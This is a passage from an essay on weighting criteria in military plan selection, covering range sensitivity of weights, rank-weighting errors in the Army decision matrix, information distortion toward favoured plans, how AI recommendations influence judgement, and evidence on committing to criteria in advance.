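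Every row reflects the opinion that aircraft matter more than missiles, but adding one word to the AHP answer changes the winner from B to A. Someone who worked out the fourth column before scoring the plans would probably notice that 7.5 and 35 represent very different opinions, but the weights alone make those opinions look similar.

### People adjust too little when ranges change

In theory, a weight should shrink in proportion when its range shrinks. If the aircraft scale for the raid runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 8, the weight on aircraft should fall from 2/3 to 1/3. Psychologists have tested whether people make this adjustment since at least 1978. In *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, a study for the U.S. Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) found that importance weights hardly responded to ranges.

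Later work found that whether weights respond to a criterion's range depends on the method used to elicit them. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared direct ratings of importance, swing weights and trade-offs in two experiments. Direct ratings did not respond reliably to the range. Swing weights and trade-offs did, though less than the theory requires. Trade-offs also put more weight on the most important criterion than the other methods did.

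Researchers measure how far weights adjust to a change in an attribute's range with an index that is 0 when the weights do not change and 1 when they change as much as they should. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports that Fischer's direct ratings scored 0.12, swing weights 0.62 and trade-offs between 0.63 and 0.78. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* also reports an experiment in which AHP and direct ratings were significantly less responsive than swing weights and trade-offs. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (Von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993), the index averaged 0.34. Riabacke and colleagues concluded in 2012 that no method had yet fully met the adjustment requirement in an experiment.

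Von Nitzsch and Weber suggest that people start from a general idea of how important something is, based on past experience, and adjust it slightly for the range in front of them. Experiments by the psychologists Beattie and Baron, which Monat summarises, fit that explanation. Weights did not respond to the range in five of their six experiments, and the exception used made-up scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that participants could not connect to anything they knew. If this is right, experienced commanders may adjust less than novices, because they have a firmer idea of what heavy losses are. That would be a drawback when the staff ask for weights on a scale the commander hasn't thought about.

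How much the error matters depends on the case. In the raid, B wins again on the ranges taken from the three plans if the commander moves the weight only about a sixth of the way from 2/3 to 1/3. The error is harder to correct in Monat's example. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and compares three cars costing $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. When each criterion is scored from the worst to the best of the three cars, the cheapest car wins easily, although it has the worst mileage and styling and is only $200 cheaper than the best car. When Monat adjusted the weights to an index of 0.62, about as well as Fischer's participants did with swing weights, the cheapest car still won by 5.07 to 4.94. On a price scale from $12,000 to $20,000, the best car wins comfortably.

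Analysts disagree about the remedy. According to Monat, Weber and Borcherding (1993) concluded in their survey, *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making*, that analysts should not use methods that rely on judgments of importance. Monat would let people judge general importance, since they naturally think that way, and fix the scale by asking each person for the best and worst levels they can realistically imagine.

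Monat tested the idea on 42 graduate students and staff. With importance weights and fixed scales, all of them ranked three cars in the order he considered correct. With swing weights and scales taken from the options, six of the 42 put the third-best car above the second. A similar test with televisions found a larger difference between the methods, and one with electric guitars found almost none. But Monat designed the tests so that the options had nearly identical values on a heavily weighted criterion, which is where scales taken from the options do worst. It is also arguable whether the six were wrong, because the third car was $100 cheaper than the second and only slightly worse. And since he changed the scales and the weighting method together, we can't tell from the results which of them helped.

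Judging by the formula, using swing weights on fixed scales would not count the range twice, although Monat suspected it would and so did not test it. A score describes where a plan falls within the range, and the weight describes what the whole range is worth, so the calculation needs both. Plain importance weights work on a fixed scale only if the person had that scale in mind when giving them. Monat's participants did not share a scale. The worst price they could imagine for an ordinary family car ran from $22,000 to $60,000, and the best from $10,000 to $22,000. If "heavy losses" means four aircraft to a commander and eight to the operations officer, the same weight of 2/3 implies 20 missiles per aircraft for the commander and 10 for the operations officer.

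### What officers mean by important

Army researchers looked into the meaning of importance with officers rather than students. Hamm (1992), in *Evaluation of Relative Importance Judgment Methods in the Context of Causal Prediction*, mailed a questionnaire to 520 officers enrolled in the Army staff college's correspondence programme, and 153 returned it. They read about two operations, a battalion attack across a river and a search for a helicopter that had crashed in a foggy valley. For each one they judged how important eight factors, such as enemy strength or the depth of the river, were to the success of the commander's plan. Every officer used two of five methods:

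- marking each factor as important or not
- ranking the factors
- rating them, starting from 10 for a fairly unimportant one
- estimating how the chance of success would change if the factor changed in a stated way
- saying whether each factor was necessary or sufficient for success.

An officer's rankings and ratings were fairly consistent with each other, correlating at 0.87 for the river and 0.94 for the helicopter, where 1 would be a perfect match. Officers agreed much less with one another. The correlation between two officers using the same method averaged 0.27 for changes in the chance of success, 0.20 for ratings and 0.17 for rankings. Hamm offers several possible reasons, including brief scenarios, little practice with the methods and honest differences of opinion. He also suspects a basic confusion about what relative importance means.

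The method with the most agreement was also the one that specified the change. Officers estimated the chance of success if the enemy were at 75% strength rather than 50%, instead of judging how important enemy strength was. This resembles a swing from one stated level to another. It probably helped that everyone was considering the same difference, but the advantage was modest. Officers liked this method almost as much as ranking, which 42 of the 61 who tried it preferred to their other method. Only 17 of 52 preferred rating.

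Hamm's study concerned what predicts success, not what commanders value, so the officers' disagreement about the fog was about facts. With the method that asked for chances of success, 33 officers thought the mission would be less likely to succeed if the fog lifted, 16 thought it would be more likely and 9 saw no difference. Two commanders could disagree about the fog and still agree on how many missiles an aircraft is worth, so the low correlations don't show that commanders' priorities differ as much.

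The study is still a reason to interpret commanders' words carefully. A commander who calls enemy air defences "the most important factor" may be making a forecast, which the staff would mistake for a priority if they turned it into a weight. The forecast belongs in the estimate of how many aircraft each plan will lose. If it also increases a weight, the staff will count the same danger twice.

### Errors in weighting ranks

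Schropfer (2016), an Army captain, describes two mistakes staffs make when they weight ranks in the Army's decision matrix.

The most important criterion should have the largest multiplier, because a larger multiplier widens the gap between first and second place. With a weight of 1, the two plans get 1 and 2, one point apart. With a weight of 2, they get 2 and 4, two points apart. Some staffs reverse the weights because officers assume that, since a low total is good, the most important criterion should have the smallest multiplier. This penalizes second place on a minor criterion more than second place on the main one. Schropfer's table for the correct method mistakenly lists the second plan's rank on the main criterion as 1, but the plan's totals only add up if the rank is 2.

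Other staffs make one weight so large that it cancels out the rest. In Schropfer's example, plan A comes first on the most important criterion and plan B comes first on the other three.

| Criterion | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 6 | rank 1: 6 | rank 2: 12 |
| More important | 3 | rank 2: 6 | rank 1: 3 |
| Less important | 2 | rank 2: 4 | rank 1: 2 |
| Least important | 1 | rank 2: 2 | rank 1: 1 |
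| Total | | 18 | 18 |

The totals tie, and staffs break the tie in favour of the plan that does better on the main criterion, so A wins. With a weight of 5 instead of 6, the totals are 17 and 16 and B wins. Schropfer's rule is that the largest weight should be at least 1 less than the sum of the others. He adds that staffs violate this rule most often when they have three criteria or fewer. Doubling the weight of one of three equally weighted criteria violates it, because 2 is not less than 1 + 1. His own example of correct weighting also violates it, since it has only two criteria and gives one double weight.

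The problem the rule addresses comes from scoring by rank, not from large weights. In the raid, the weight on aircraft is 2/3, twice the weight on missiles, yet on the fixed ranges B still beats A despite losing one more aircraft. The large weight doesn't swamp the other criterion because losing one aircraft lowers the aircraft score only slightly. Ranks don't show how small that drop is, so with weights of 2 and 1, A wins with the lower total, 4 to 5. A commander may sincerely believe that eight aircraft matter more than everything else on the list put together, and capping the weight would misstate that belief. If the staff replace the ranks with scores on a stated range, they can keep the large weight.

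Others have proposed changing the matrix. The thesis *Enhancing the military decision making process* (2010) suggests a distance-based scoring method and a sensitivity analysis for the staff and commander. Brender's risk-based method shows the commander the actual numbers, for example that suppressing enemy air defences gains sixty minutes and a deception gains thirty. But he leaves the planner to decide whether one risk is "twice or three times as important" as another, without a range for either.

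### What the commander has to fix in advance

A commander who wants to commit to priorities before seeing plans must therefore fix the ranges as well as the weights. If the commander fixes only the weights, the exchange rate between criteria will depend on the options generated later.

The ranges must come from a source other than the plans. Monat lists several, including experience, the best and worst results a person could realistically achieve, and limits that a law or customer imposes. He considers the widest conceivable range useless because real differences almost disappear on it. For the raid, the upper limit for losses might be the level at which the commander would call off the operation, and the lower limit for missiles might be the smallest number that could open a gap in the defences.

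Army benchmarks can supply part of this. In *MDMP & Risk* (Barton, 2025), an Army major advises staffs to set benchmarks based on the danger they face. If the enemy reserve will probably arrive in 30 minutes, the benchmark for readying a hasty defence should probably be 30 minutes. But a benchmark gives only one of the two levels needed to define a swing. Value may also change sharply at the benchmark, since a delay from 29 to 31 minutes could matter more than one from 10 to 12. The commander would then need a value curve with a steep drop near 30 minutes instead of a straight line.

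The staff also need a rule for plans that fall outside the range. If a plan would lose ten aircraft, they can extend the line and score it at −0.25, or reject it because it exceeds the commander's limit. They must not stretch the scale and keep the same weights. Monat mentions analysts who avoid extremes by defining a "neutral" and a "good" level and letting options score below neutral or above good. An Army benchmark could serve as the neutral level.

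Ranges sometimes have to change, for instance when half the missiles go to another unit. Since people adjust their weights too little, the staff should not ask the commander to guess new ones. They can multiply each weight by the new range divided by the old one, then rescale the results to add up to 1. If the aircraft range narrows from eight to two, 2/3 becomes 1/6, the weight on missiles stays at 1/3, and rescaling gives 1/3 and 2/3. When the ranges are taken from the three raid plans, these weights give scores of 0.33 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.67 for C, the same order as on the fixed ranges. This method works only for straight-line scores. With a curve, the staff have to read the value of each new endpoint off the old curve before they rescale.

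## How criteria and scores shift toward a favoured option

A commander who has not fixed the ranges and weights in advance can still change them when the staff presents its plans. By then the commander often favours one plan, perhaps because the staff briefed it first or because it resembles something that worked before. The commander then tends to interpret new information as supporting that plan and to see the criteria on which it does well as more important. As a result, the final comparison shows a clearer winner than the evidence supports.

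Suppose the air commander planning the raid has come to like Plan C, which uses the fewest missiles but scores slightly below Plan B on the fixed ranges. The commander or the staff could put C ahead by adding a criterion, changing a weight or changing a score. The figures below are invented.

| Change | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|
| None | **0.85** | 0.83 |
| Add preparation time as a criterion, worth 25 points beside 100 for aircraft and 50 for missiles | 0.81 | **0.84** |
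| Cut the weight on aircraft from 0.67 to 0.55 | 0.84 | **0.86** |
| Raise the estimate of missiles B needs from 18 to 22 | 0.82 | **0.83** |

The new criterion helps C because C is ready in 6 hours and B in 12, on a range from 24 hours to 4. With the lower weight, an aircraft is now worth 6 missiles instead of 10. The new estimate could come from a staff officer who likes C and takes a vague report about the airfield's radar to mean that B will need four more missiles.

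All three changes are easy to defend and may even be right. A commander who commits to criteria and weights before options are generated rules out the first two, at least on paper. The scores can still shift, because they can't be assigned until the options exist.

### Measuring information distortion

People tend to read new evidence as more favourable to the option currently ahead than it is, without meaning to. Psychologists call this information distortion. Edward Russo and colleagues measured it in *Predecisional distortion of product information* (1998), in which they gave people fairly neutral information about two hypothetical brands, one attribute at a time. Once one brand took the lead, people judged the next attribute to be more favourable to that brand than it was. They did so even though they had no earlier preference between the brands, and even when nobody had asked them to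 choose. The distortion was about twice as large as the better-known kind that follows a decision, when people favour what they have already picked. If strong information put the other brand ahead, people began to distort in its favour.

Measuring the shift toward a favoured option requires a group with no favourite. Miller, DeKay and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences*, had 431 students choose between pairs of risky options, such as two gambles, two medical treatments or two transport plans that might win a mayor votes. The students learned five facts about each pair, one at a time. The first fact strongly favoured one option and the fourth strongly favoured the other. After each fact, students rated on a nine-point scale how strongly that fact alone favoured either option, then said which option was leading.

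A control group of 84 other students rated the same facts, but each fact concerned a different pair of options, so no favourite could emerge. The researchers subtracted the control group's average rating from each chooser's rating and counted the difference as positive if it favoured the leader. For example, if the control group's average for a fact was 5.7 and a student whose leader was at the low end of the scale rated it 4, the distortion was 1.7 points.

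The average distortion was 0.46 points on a nine-point scale, and it varied little between money, medicine and politics. This is small for a single fact, but it applies to one fact after another. Students chose an option 65% of the time when the opening fact favoured it and 38% when the opening fact favoured its rival, although everyone eventually saw the same five facts. The researchers estimated that a little over half of that effect passed through the distorted ratings.

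Other groups have shown more distortion. Miller and colleagues cite averages of 0.43 for people choosing between two real wines and 1.37 for professional salespeople choosing between two hypothetical restaurants. The tasks differ too much to show that professionals distort more, but the salespeople's experience evidently did not prevent distortion.

Practice reduced distortion by about 40% over four similar problems, but the opening fact influenced the final choice as much as before. In a second experiment with 214 students, those who could see all the earlier facts on the page distorted new ones by 1.16 points, compared with 0.41 for those who had to remember them. The reminders probably strengthened the first group's early preference. That group's final choices were no more biased, however, possibly because the students reassessed the evidence once they had all the facts. A staff that can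 see all its evidence in a matrix on the wall might show the same pattern.

Each of these ratings reflects both the weight a student gave a criterion and the gap between the options' scores on it, so a shift in a rating could come from either. A student who says that a lower chance of losing "strongly favours" a gamble may be exaggerating the difference between the gambles, or may have started to care more about losses.

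### When there is only one option

A planning system that returns a single recommended plan gives the commander no rival to compare it with. Some theories would predict no distortion in this case, because they assume that people distort evidence to separate the options. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*. They asked 118 students to imagine that an aunt had given them $150 towards a handheld organiser. The students read six descriptions of one model. Half read first about its useful functions, and the other half read first that it cost $199. Pretests had shown the other four descriptions to be neutral.

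Students who began with the functions rated those neutral descriptions at 6.06 out of 9 on average, compared with 4.86 for students who began with the price. They rated the price at 4.06 when it came first and 5.02 when it came fifth, after a good start. At the end, 48% of the functions-first group and 22% of the price-first group said they would buy the organiser. A weak early preference was enough, since only 44% of the functions-first group leaned towards buying after the opening description.

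In a second study, 54 students assessed scholarship applicants one at a time and formed their own first impressions. They rated later information 1.1 to 1.4 points from the neutral midpoint, in the direction of that impression. This is weaker evidence, because a generous student would rate both the first item and later ones highly without distorting anything. The organiser experiment avoids the problem by assigning the opening description.

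By analogy, the order in which software presents its reasons could affect a commander's judgement even if every reason is accurate. A commander who first reads that a plan gains six hours may see its long supply route as a manageable problem. One who reads about the supply route first may think six hours is too small a gain to justify it.

### Whether the shift is bias or learning

In a 2004 study by Dan Simon, Daniel Krawczyk and Keith Holyoak, which Bond and colleagues summarise, people rated information about two job offers before, during and after choosing between them. Their ratings became more closely aligned with one another and more supportive of the offer they chose.

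In *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations*, Lee and Holyoak (2021) asked 57 people to rate 100 snacks for overall appeal, pleasure and nutrition, choose one snack from each of 50 pairs, and then rate all the snacks again. After the choice, the chosen snack's ratings rose relative to the rejected snack's on all three measures. The shift in nutrition ratings is the most troubling, because wanting a snack doesn't make it more nutritious. A staff officer's estimate of the losses under a favoured plan could shift in the same way.

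The ratings moved more when the two snacks were close in overall appeal, and when one was better on pleasure and the other on nutrition. Commanders face this kind of trade-off whenever one plan saves aircraft and another saves missiles. The ratings moved in the same general pattern when people made no choice but did other tasks that made them think about the snacks, such as judging how similar two of them were.

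Lee and Holyoak write that judgements of an attribute's importance can also shift, but their experiments measured scores. The evidence that people change scores before they choose is therefore stronger than the evidence that they change weights.

Part of the shift is a statistical artefact. Ratings are noisy, so a person who picks a snack they had rated slightly too low will probably rate it higher next time, without any change of mind. To allow for this, researchers have some people rate everything twice before they choose. In a number of studies, the gap between chosen and rejected options grew more when the choice came between the two ratings than when it came after both. Lee and Holyoak cite a 2021 meta-analysis by Enisman and colleagues in support.

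The larger disagreement is over whether the shift is a fault. In *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice* (Lee and Holyoak, 2023), 178 people chose between snacks, and some rated both snacks on screen before reporting their choice. Their ratings had already spread apart by then, and moved partway back soon afterwards. A wider spread went with more consistent choices, greater confidence and faster answers. Lee and Holyoak infer that people work out what they want while they deliberate, and that the shift helps them do it. If they are right, a commander who fixes weights early may be keeping a rough first estimate.

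That explanation fits the snack results better than the gamble results. Miller and colleagues randomized the order of the facts, so the order carried no information about which gamble was better. Students who were only refining their preferences should have made the same choices whichever fact came first.

### Officers filling in a decision matrix

*The Effects of Procedural Structure and Computer Support* (Fallesen, Carter and colleagues, 1992) reports an experiment for the Army Research Institute whose participants were closer to a division staff than students choosing snacks. The 28 officers, all but one of them majors or above, worked in pairs for a day on a division's attack in Western Europe.

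The division commander's guidance named two plans, one with the main attack in the north and the other with it in the south. A panel of experts preferred the southern plan. The northern plan looked easier at first because the enemy was weaker there, but it required a night crossing of the Fulda, an unfordable river, against dug-in troops. Four pairs could compare the plans however they liked. Five pairs followed nine steps from Army doctrine on worksheets, and five followed the same steps on a computer.

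The ten pairs who followed the steps predicted losses, duration and other results for each important event in the battle, added them up and turned the totals into scores from 1 to 9. They set weights after the war game, as the battalion staffs that Davis described did. In the same step, they scored the plans on what the researchers called subjective factors, such as risk and flexibility. The procedure called for giving the highest weight to the measure with the greatest influence on the selection. A pair that already preferred the south could follow that instruction honestly by giving the most weight to whatever had made them prefer it.

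The plans' totals for predicted battle results typically differed by less than 6%, and the officers rated their confidence in the predictions at only 2 out of 5 on average. The totals for subjective factors differed by 18% or more, and in all ten pairs they favoured the plan the pair chose. Three pairs chose the south although their predicted results favoured the north. Fallesen and colleagues concluded that the pairs "seemed to load the subjective factors" to match their choice.

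The weights themselves tell less than one might hope. These are some of the averages, with the number of pairs that used each factor:

| Factor | Pairs | Average weight | Experts' weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accomplishing the mission (subjective) | 9 | 95 | 100 |
| Length of the battle (predicted) | 8 | 90 | 80 |
| Own equipment losses (predicted) | 8 | 74 | 100 |
| Help to later operations (subjective) | 9 | 71 | 40 |
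| Flexibility (subjective) | 8 | 60 | 80 |
| Risk (subjective) | 8 | 53 | 80 |

The pairs gave risk and flexibility less weight than the experts did, which is not what one would expect if they were inflating every subjective factor. But nobody recorded their weights before they had a favourite, so we can't tell from the table whether the weights moved. If the pairs did adjust the matrix to match their choice, they more likely did it through the scores, because risk and flexibility had no unit of measurement, and scoring the most heavily weighted factor, accomplishing the mission, is close to judging which plan is better. A pair that believed in the southern plan would naturally give it a high score on that factor.

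The subjective scores may also have been the soundest part of the matrix. The danger in the north came from the combination of the river, the darkness and the enemy's position, and it was lost when officers added up results across the whole battle. Fallesen and colleagues suggest that officers used headings such as risk to "pigeon hole" what they had noticed. Eight of the ten pairs chose the plan that the experts preferred. However, a reader cannot tell from the matrix whether a score under a vague heading reflects sound judgement or rationalization.

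Doctrine required officers to analyse and compare all the plans before settling on one, and the schedule put that decision about 85% of the way through the working time. Thirteen of the 14 pairs reached a conclusion before that stage, four of them in the first half of the task. Concluding early did no measurable harm. In five pairs at least one officer later switched plans, in four cases to the plan the experts preferred, and pairs that concluded early did not write significantly worse justifications.

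This shows that an early favourite can lose, but not that the officers read the evidence neutrally. Russo's consumers also switched brands, then distorted the evidence in favour of the new one. With only 14 pairs, the experiment could have missed moderate harm.

The best evidence for the matrix is that the pairs who followed the steps justified their choices significantly better than those who worked freely, and eight of the ten chose the south, compared with two of the four. Fallesen and colleagues think that predicting each event made officers picture the battle, even when the numbers were guesses. But the researchers also gave these pairs the experts' lists of facts and critical events partway through, so that they would all war-game from the same starting point. The pairs who worked freely received neither list, yet the judges awarded marks for noticing the dug-in enemy reserve, the river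 crossing and the shortage of bridges, which the lists covered. Observers also judged only one of the four free pairs to have adequate knowledge of the task and of tactics, compared with seven of the other ten. Both differences may explain some of the advantage.

Four of the five pairs with paper worksheets made arithmetic errors, though none changed the outcome. Fallesen and colleagues doubted that a weighted sum suits a problem in which one event can ruin a plan. They thought officers did better when they looked for reasons a plan might fail.

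### When a machine names the favourite

AI planning software could create a favourite before the commander has formed any view. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) argues that information from an AI system shapes how people reason about a decision, so the usual approach of studying whether they accept or ignore a recommendation is too narrow.

In an early demonstration, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) had members of the public decide on pretrial release and government loans, with or without a score for the risk of a bad outcome. The scores changed both people's estimates of risk and how much weight they gave it. People shown a score reacted more strongly to increases in risk in the pretrial cases and became more cautious in the loan cases. Both decisions also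 involve aims that the software did not score, such as protecting a defendant's liberty or meeting a family's need for money.

The scores came from simple statistical predictors, and the experiment predates today's AI systems, but the problem is general. A planning tool that forecasts casualties precisely and gives no information about the town beside the road may lead a commander to care more about casualties than before.

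A recommendation adds to a prediction a rule for turning it into an action. Albright, a researcher quoted in the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, points out that algorithms can influence judges' bail decisions through both predictions and recommendations, and that researchers need to study the two separately. If software estimates that Plan C will lose two aircraft, it supplies a score, but a recommendation of Plan C also depends on how many missiles an aircraft is taken to be worth, whether or not the software shows that number.

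In recent experiments, people moved their scores towards the machine's, which is sometimes the right response. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people revised forecasts after seeing advice. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it outright), they gave a weight of 0.65 to a company's AI system and 0.55 each to a personal AI tool and a human expert. The uncertainty ranges overlapped widely, so the company's system may have had no advantage. These weights measure how much people relied on an adviser, not how much they valued each objective. A commander who moves a casualty estimate towards a good forecast has learned something without changing any priorities.

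*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) is closer to a choice between plans. People ranked stocks, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then revise their rankings. Those who had disagreed most with the AI moved furthest towards its ranking (a correlation of 0.40). This is partly mechanical, since someone who already agrees with the AI cannot move closer to it. But people shifted towards the AI in how likely they were to invest as well as in how they ranked the stocks.

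The reasons an AI gives seem to matter as much as its recommendation. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports that AI advice on moral questions influenced people about as much as pressure from other people did when the AI gave its reasoning, and less when it did not. The researchers suggest that people take the AI's arguments into their own reasoning, which for a commander could amount to adding a criterion. A system that recommends Plan C because it "keeps the launchers free for the next raid" introduces a consideration that may not have been on the commander's list and on which Plan C does well.

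Software can also strengthen a preference that someone already holds. Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022), in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, asked 248 British family doctors for a first diagnosis in each of two written cases. In one case, they then showed the doctors a decision aid's list of 12 possible diagnoses. The doctors could request more information, which the researchers had written to be neutral, and rated how far it supported their own diagnosis.

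Doctors who had seen the list rated the neutral information as more supportive of their first idea, by about 0.37 points on a 0-to-10 scale, although the researchers had expected the list to raise doubts. The researchers suspect that many doctors found their own diagnosis on the list and took that as confirmation. The effect is small, and order may have contributed to it because the case with the list always came second. The list had no reliable effect on how much information doctors requested or how often they changed their minds. The doctors' own certainty mattered more. Each extra point of certainty added about half a point to the support they saw in the neutral information. Earlier trials had found that such lists make diagnoses more accurate, so the effect is no reason to withhold them.

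An AI planning system that produces a dozen options will often include something close to the plan the commander already had in mind. The evidence from doctors suggests that the commander may find this reassuring even if the system only listed the plan and did not recommend it. Agreement with a machine can also impress other people. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025), a study of U.S. pretrial hearings, raises the possibility that risk scores lend legitimacy to the officials who use them.

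The 2026 experiments measured forecasts, rankings and moral judgements, so they do not show whether machine advice changes how much of one objective people will give up for another. Researchers could test this directly by asking commanders how many missiles an aircraft is worth, showing them a system's recommended plan and its reasons, and then asking the same question again.

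## Whether committing to criteria first stops the shift

A commander who approves criteria and weights before the staff draws up plans leaves a record that is awkward to contradict later. Psychologists have tested whether committing first also changes the choice, mostly with people picking job applicants, hotels or backpacks. It often reduces favouritism, but how much depends heavily on how specific the criteria are. Fixed criteria do not stop people from adjusting the forecasts used to score the options.

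### Hiring a police chief

In 2005 the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to evaluate male and female applicants for jobs associated with one sex, such as police chief. For stereotypically male jobs, evaluators changed their view of what the job required in ways that favored the male applicants. Their ratings of the applicants' traits, such as toughness or communication skills, did not depend on sex. The evaluators had changed the weights they gave the criteria, whereas the people choosing snacks in the experiments described earlier changed their scores.

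In another experiment in the same series, people committed to the importance of specific criteria before they learned the applicant's sex, and the discrimination disappeared. A commander who approves weights before seeing any plans does something close to this, and later researchers often cite the experiment as the reason to expect commitment to work.

The evidence has since weakened. In *Creative destruction in science* (2020), Tierney, Hardy, Uhlmann and colleagues noted that the original experiments used small samples. They ran a much larger study with materials from the first 2005 experiment and a 2007 follow-up, but did not repeat the commitment step. Male evaluators slightly preferred the female applicant, by 0.13 standard deviations, and female evaluators had no consistent preference. Of 194 researchers who forecast the result, 184 had expected male evaluators to favour male applicants.

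The applicant's sex had no overall effect on the criteria either. But evaluators who considered themselves highly objective chose criteria that suited the woman, the reverse of the 2005 result. Tierney and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people now recognise this kind of study and take care not to look sexist.

The replication therefore neither confirms nor refutes the effect of commitment, but most of the shift that commitment was supposed to prevent did not appear in it. The evidence for commitment still comes from one small experiment. The reversal also matters to a staff that would rather correct for bias than prevent it, because they would need to know which way people lean, and almost all the experts guessed wrong. Setting the criteria early doesn't require knowing the direction of the bias.

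### Thirty remedies compared

Roy, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test of commitment in *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment*. They invited researchers to submit remedies for favouritism and tested 30 of them on more than 20,000 people.

Participants judged 64 applicants to an invented honour society and had to accept about half. Each application showed two grade averages, an interview score, a rating of the recommendation letters and a photograph. The correct decisions came from an additive value model that weighted the four qualifications equally and ignored the photograph. With each qualification scaled from 1 to 4, the better applicants totalled 14 and the others 13. Without help, participants were right about two-thirds of the time and set a lower standard for attractive applicants.

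Eight of the remedies gave people criteria or asked them to form their own. The table shows all but one, which asked people which kinds of information they ought to focus on and changed nothing. Favouritism here is the difference between the standards applied to less attractive and more attractive applicants, so zero means equal treatment. About 11,200 volunteers took part in the first round and 4,400 paid participants in the second.

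| Criteria | Correct decisions, rounds 1 and 2 | Favouritism, rounds 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5%, 67.8% | 0.10, 0.12 |
| Supplied: meet two of three cut-offs | 79.5%, 80.3% | 0.04, 0.02 |
| Supplied: above the pool's average overall | 74.6%, 73.7% | 0.03, 0.01 |
| Supplied: two cut-offs, with an exception for applicants "reasonably close" | 65.3%, 64.5% | 0.04, 0.00 |
| Own rule, after estimating the averages | 65.7%, 67.4% | 0.04, 0.04 |
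| Own cut-offs, after seeing the ranges | 67.3%, 66.7% | 0.04, 0.10 |
| Own rule, using the most important criterion | 66.2%, 65.0% | 0.03, 0.06 |
| Own minimum for every criterion | 65.4%, not repeated | 0.07, not repeated |

The two clear rules that people were given did best. The first was to accept anyone with two of the following: a science average above 3.3, excellent letters, and an interview score above 80. People practised it three times with feedback, but practice alone can't explain the result, because a separate remedy with 32 practice decisions and feedback helped only slightly.

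The researchers who wrote the supplied rules knew roughly how the task defined a qualified applicant, so the rules contained part of the answer. A commander's criteria lack that advantage. People who wrote their own rules were no more accurate than people with none. One participant's rule required one grade average above 3.5, a second above 3.1, at least good letters and an interview score above 77. Applied perfectly, that rule gives 67.2% correct decisions, about the same as people achieve without it.

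Self-made rules did better against favouritism. Across the three rounds that tested looks alone, people who estimated the averages and then wrote their own rule reduced favouritism by 0.16 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for each of the two clear supplied rules. The remaining round added a party logo to each application, and its 2,006 participants were Republicans or Democrats. Without help, the gap between the standards they set for the other party and for their own was 0.36, far larger than the gap for looks. It fell to about 0.17 among people who wrote their own rule and to 0.07 and 0.05 among those who received one. The party result is the more encouraging one, because a commander's attachment to a plan may resemble party loyalty more than a preference for attractive faces.

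The remedy with a minimum for every criterion was the one its designer explicitly presented as precommitment. Participants read about the benefits of committing in advance, set their four minimums and, in effect, promised themselves to accept only applicants who exceeded them all. Favouritism fell slightly, but the drop could have been due to chance. With 325 people in the group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, so the result doesn't show that precommitment is useless. It does suggest that reading about the benefits of commitment adds little to having a rule.

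People given the rule with an exception for applicants "reasonably close" to the cut-offs did worse than people given no rule, although following it sensibly would have produced about 70% correct decisions. Roy and colleagues suggest that the rule was too complicated, or that people interpreted "reasonably close" in unhelpful ways. Staff criteria such as "flexible" or "acceptable risk" leave at least as much room for interpretation.

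Even a good rule can be applied too strictly. People told to accept applicants who were above average overall accepted only 39% of all applicants, although half were qualified and the instructions were to accept about half. Some may have required applicants to be above average on every qualification. A headquarters that treats each benchmark as a pass mark could reject a sound plan in the same way.

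Nobody checked whether participants followed their own rules, and they could drop a rule halfway through. The results therefore measure the effect of voluntary commitment, and a procedure that applies the rule for people might reduce the shift more. For example, a spreadsheet could add up the scores, and the officer would have to explain any departure from its ranking.

### Valuing outcomes before seeing options

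The consumer experiments had people think about possible outcomes, one criterion at a time, before they saw any options. This differs from fixing weights.

Carlson and Pearo (2004), in *Limiting predecisional distortion by prior valuation of attribute components*, directly tested whether considering features in advance prevents information distortion. Some participants first looked over the features that might describe the options, without learning which option had which. They then rated the evidence without tilting it towards their current favourite, unlike participants who had not seen the features in advance. Those who had seen the features also rated them faster, which suggests that they had already evaluated them.

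Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, applied the method to three other influences that should not affect a choice. In their first three studies, half the students read a list of possible features beforehand. For backpacks, the list said that padding ranges from half an inch to one and a half inches thick, and that packs can be canvas, nylon, polyester or rubber. In the fourth study, students wrote their own list.

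| Choice | People | Irrelevant influence | Share choosing one option, without a list | Share choosing it, with a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 68 | Pictures of dollar bills or clouds on the page | 47% or 11% | 7% or 29% |
| Beach resort | 204 | Being asked which booking to keep or which to cancel | 64% or 44% | 64% or 60% |
| Hotel | 105 | A third, inferior hotel present or absent | 79% or 55% | 75% or 82% |
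| Hotel, own list | 169 | The same | 76% or 56% | 61% or 58% |

The students' importance ratings did not change in the two hotel studies, the only ones that collected them. The lists seem to have worked by fixing the value scale for each criterion, that is, what students thought of a large pool or a distant beach, without changing the criteria's weights.

The studies are small, and Carlson and Bond mostly show that an influence was statistically reliable in one group but not in the other, which is weaker than showing that the two groups differed. A rough calculation from the percentages, assuming groups of equal size, suggests that chance could explain the resort result and the fourth study, each taken alone. But the influence shrank or reversed in all four studies, and together they are fairly convincing.

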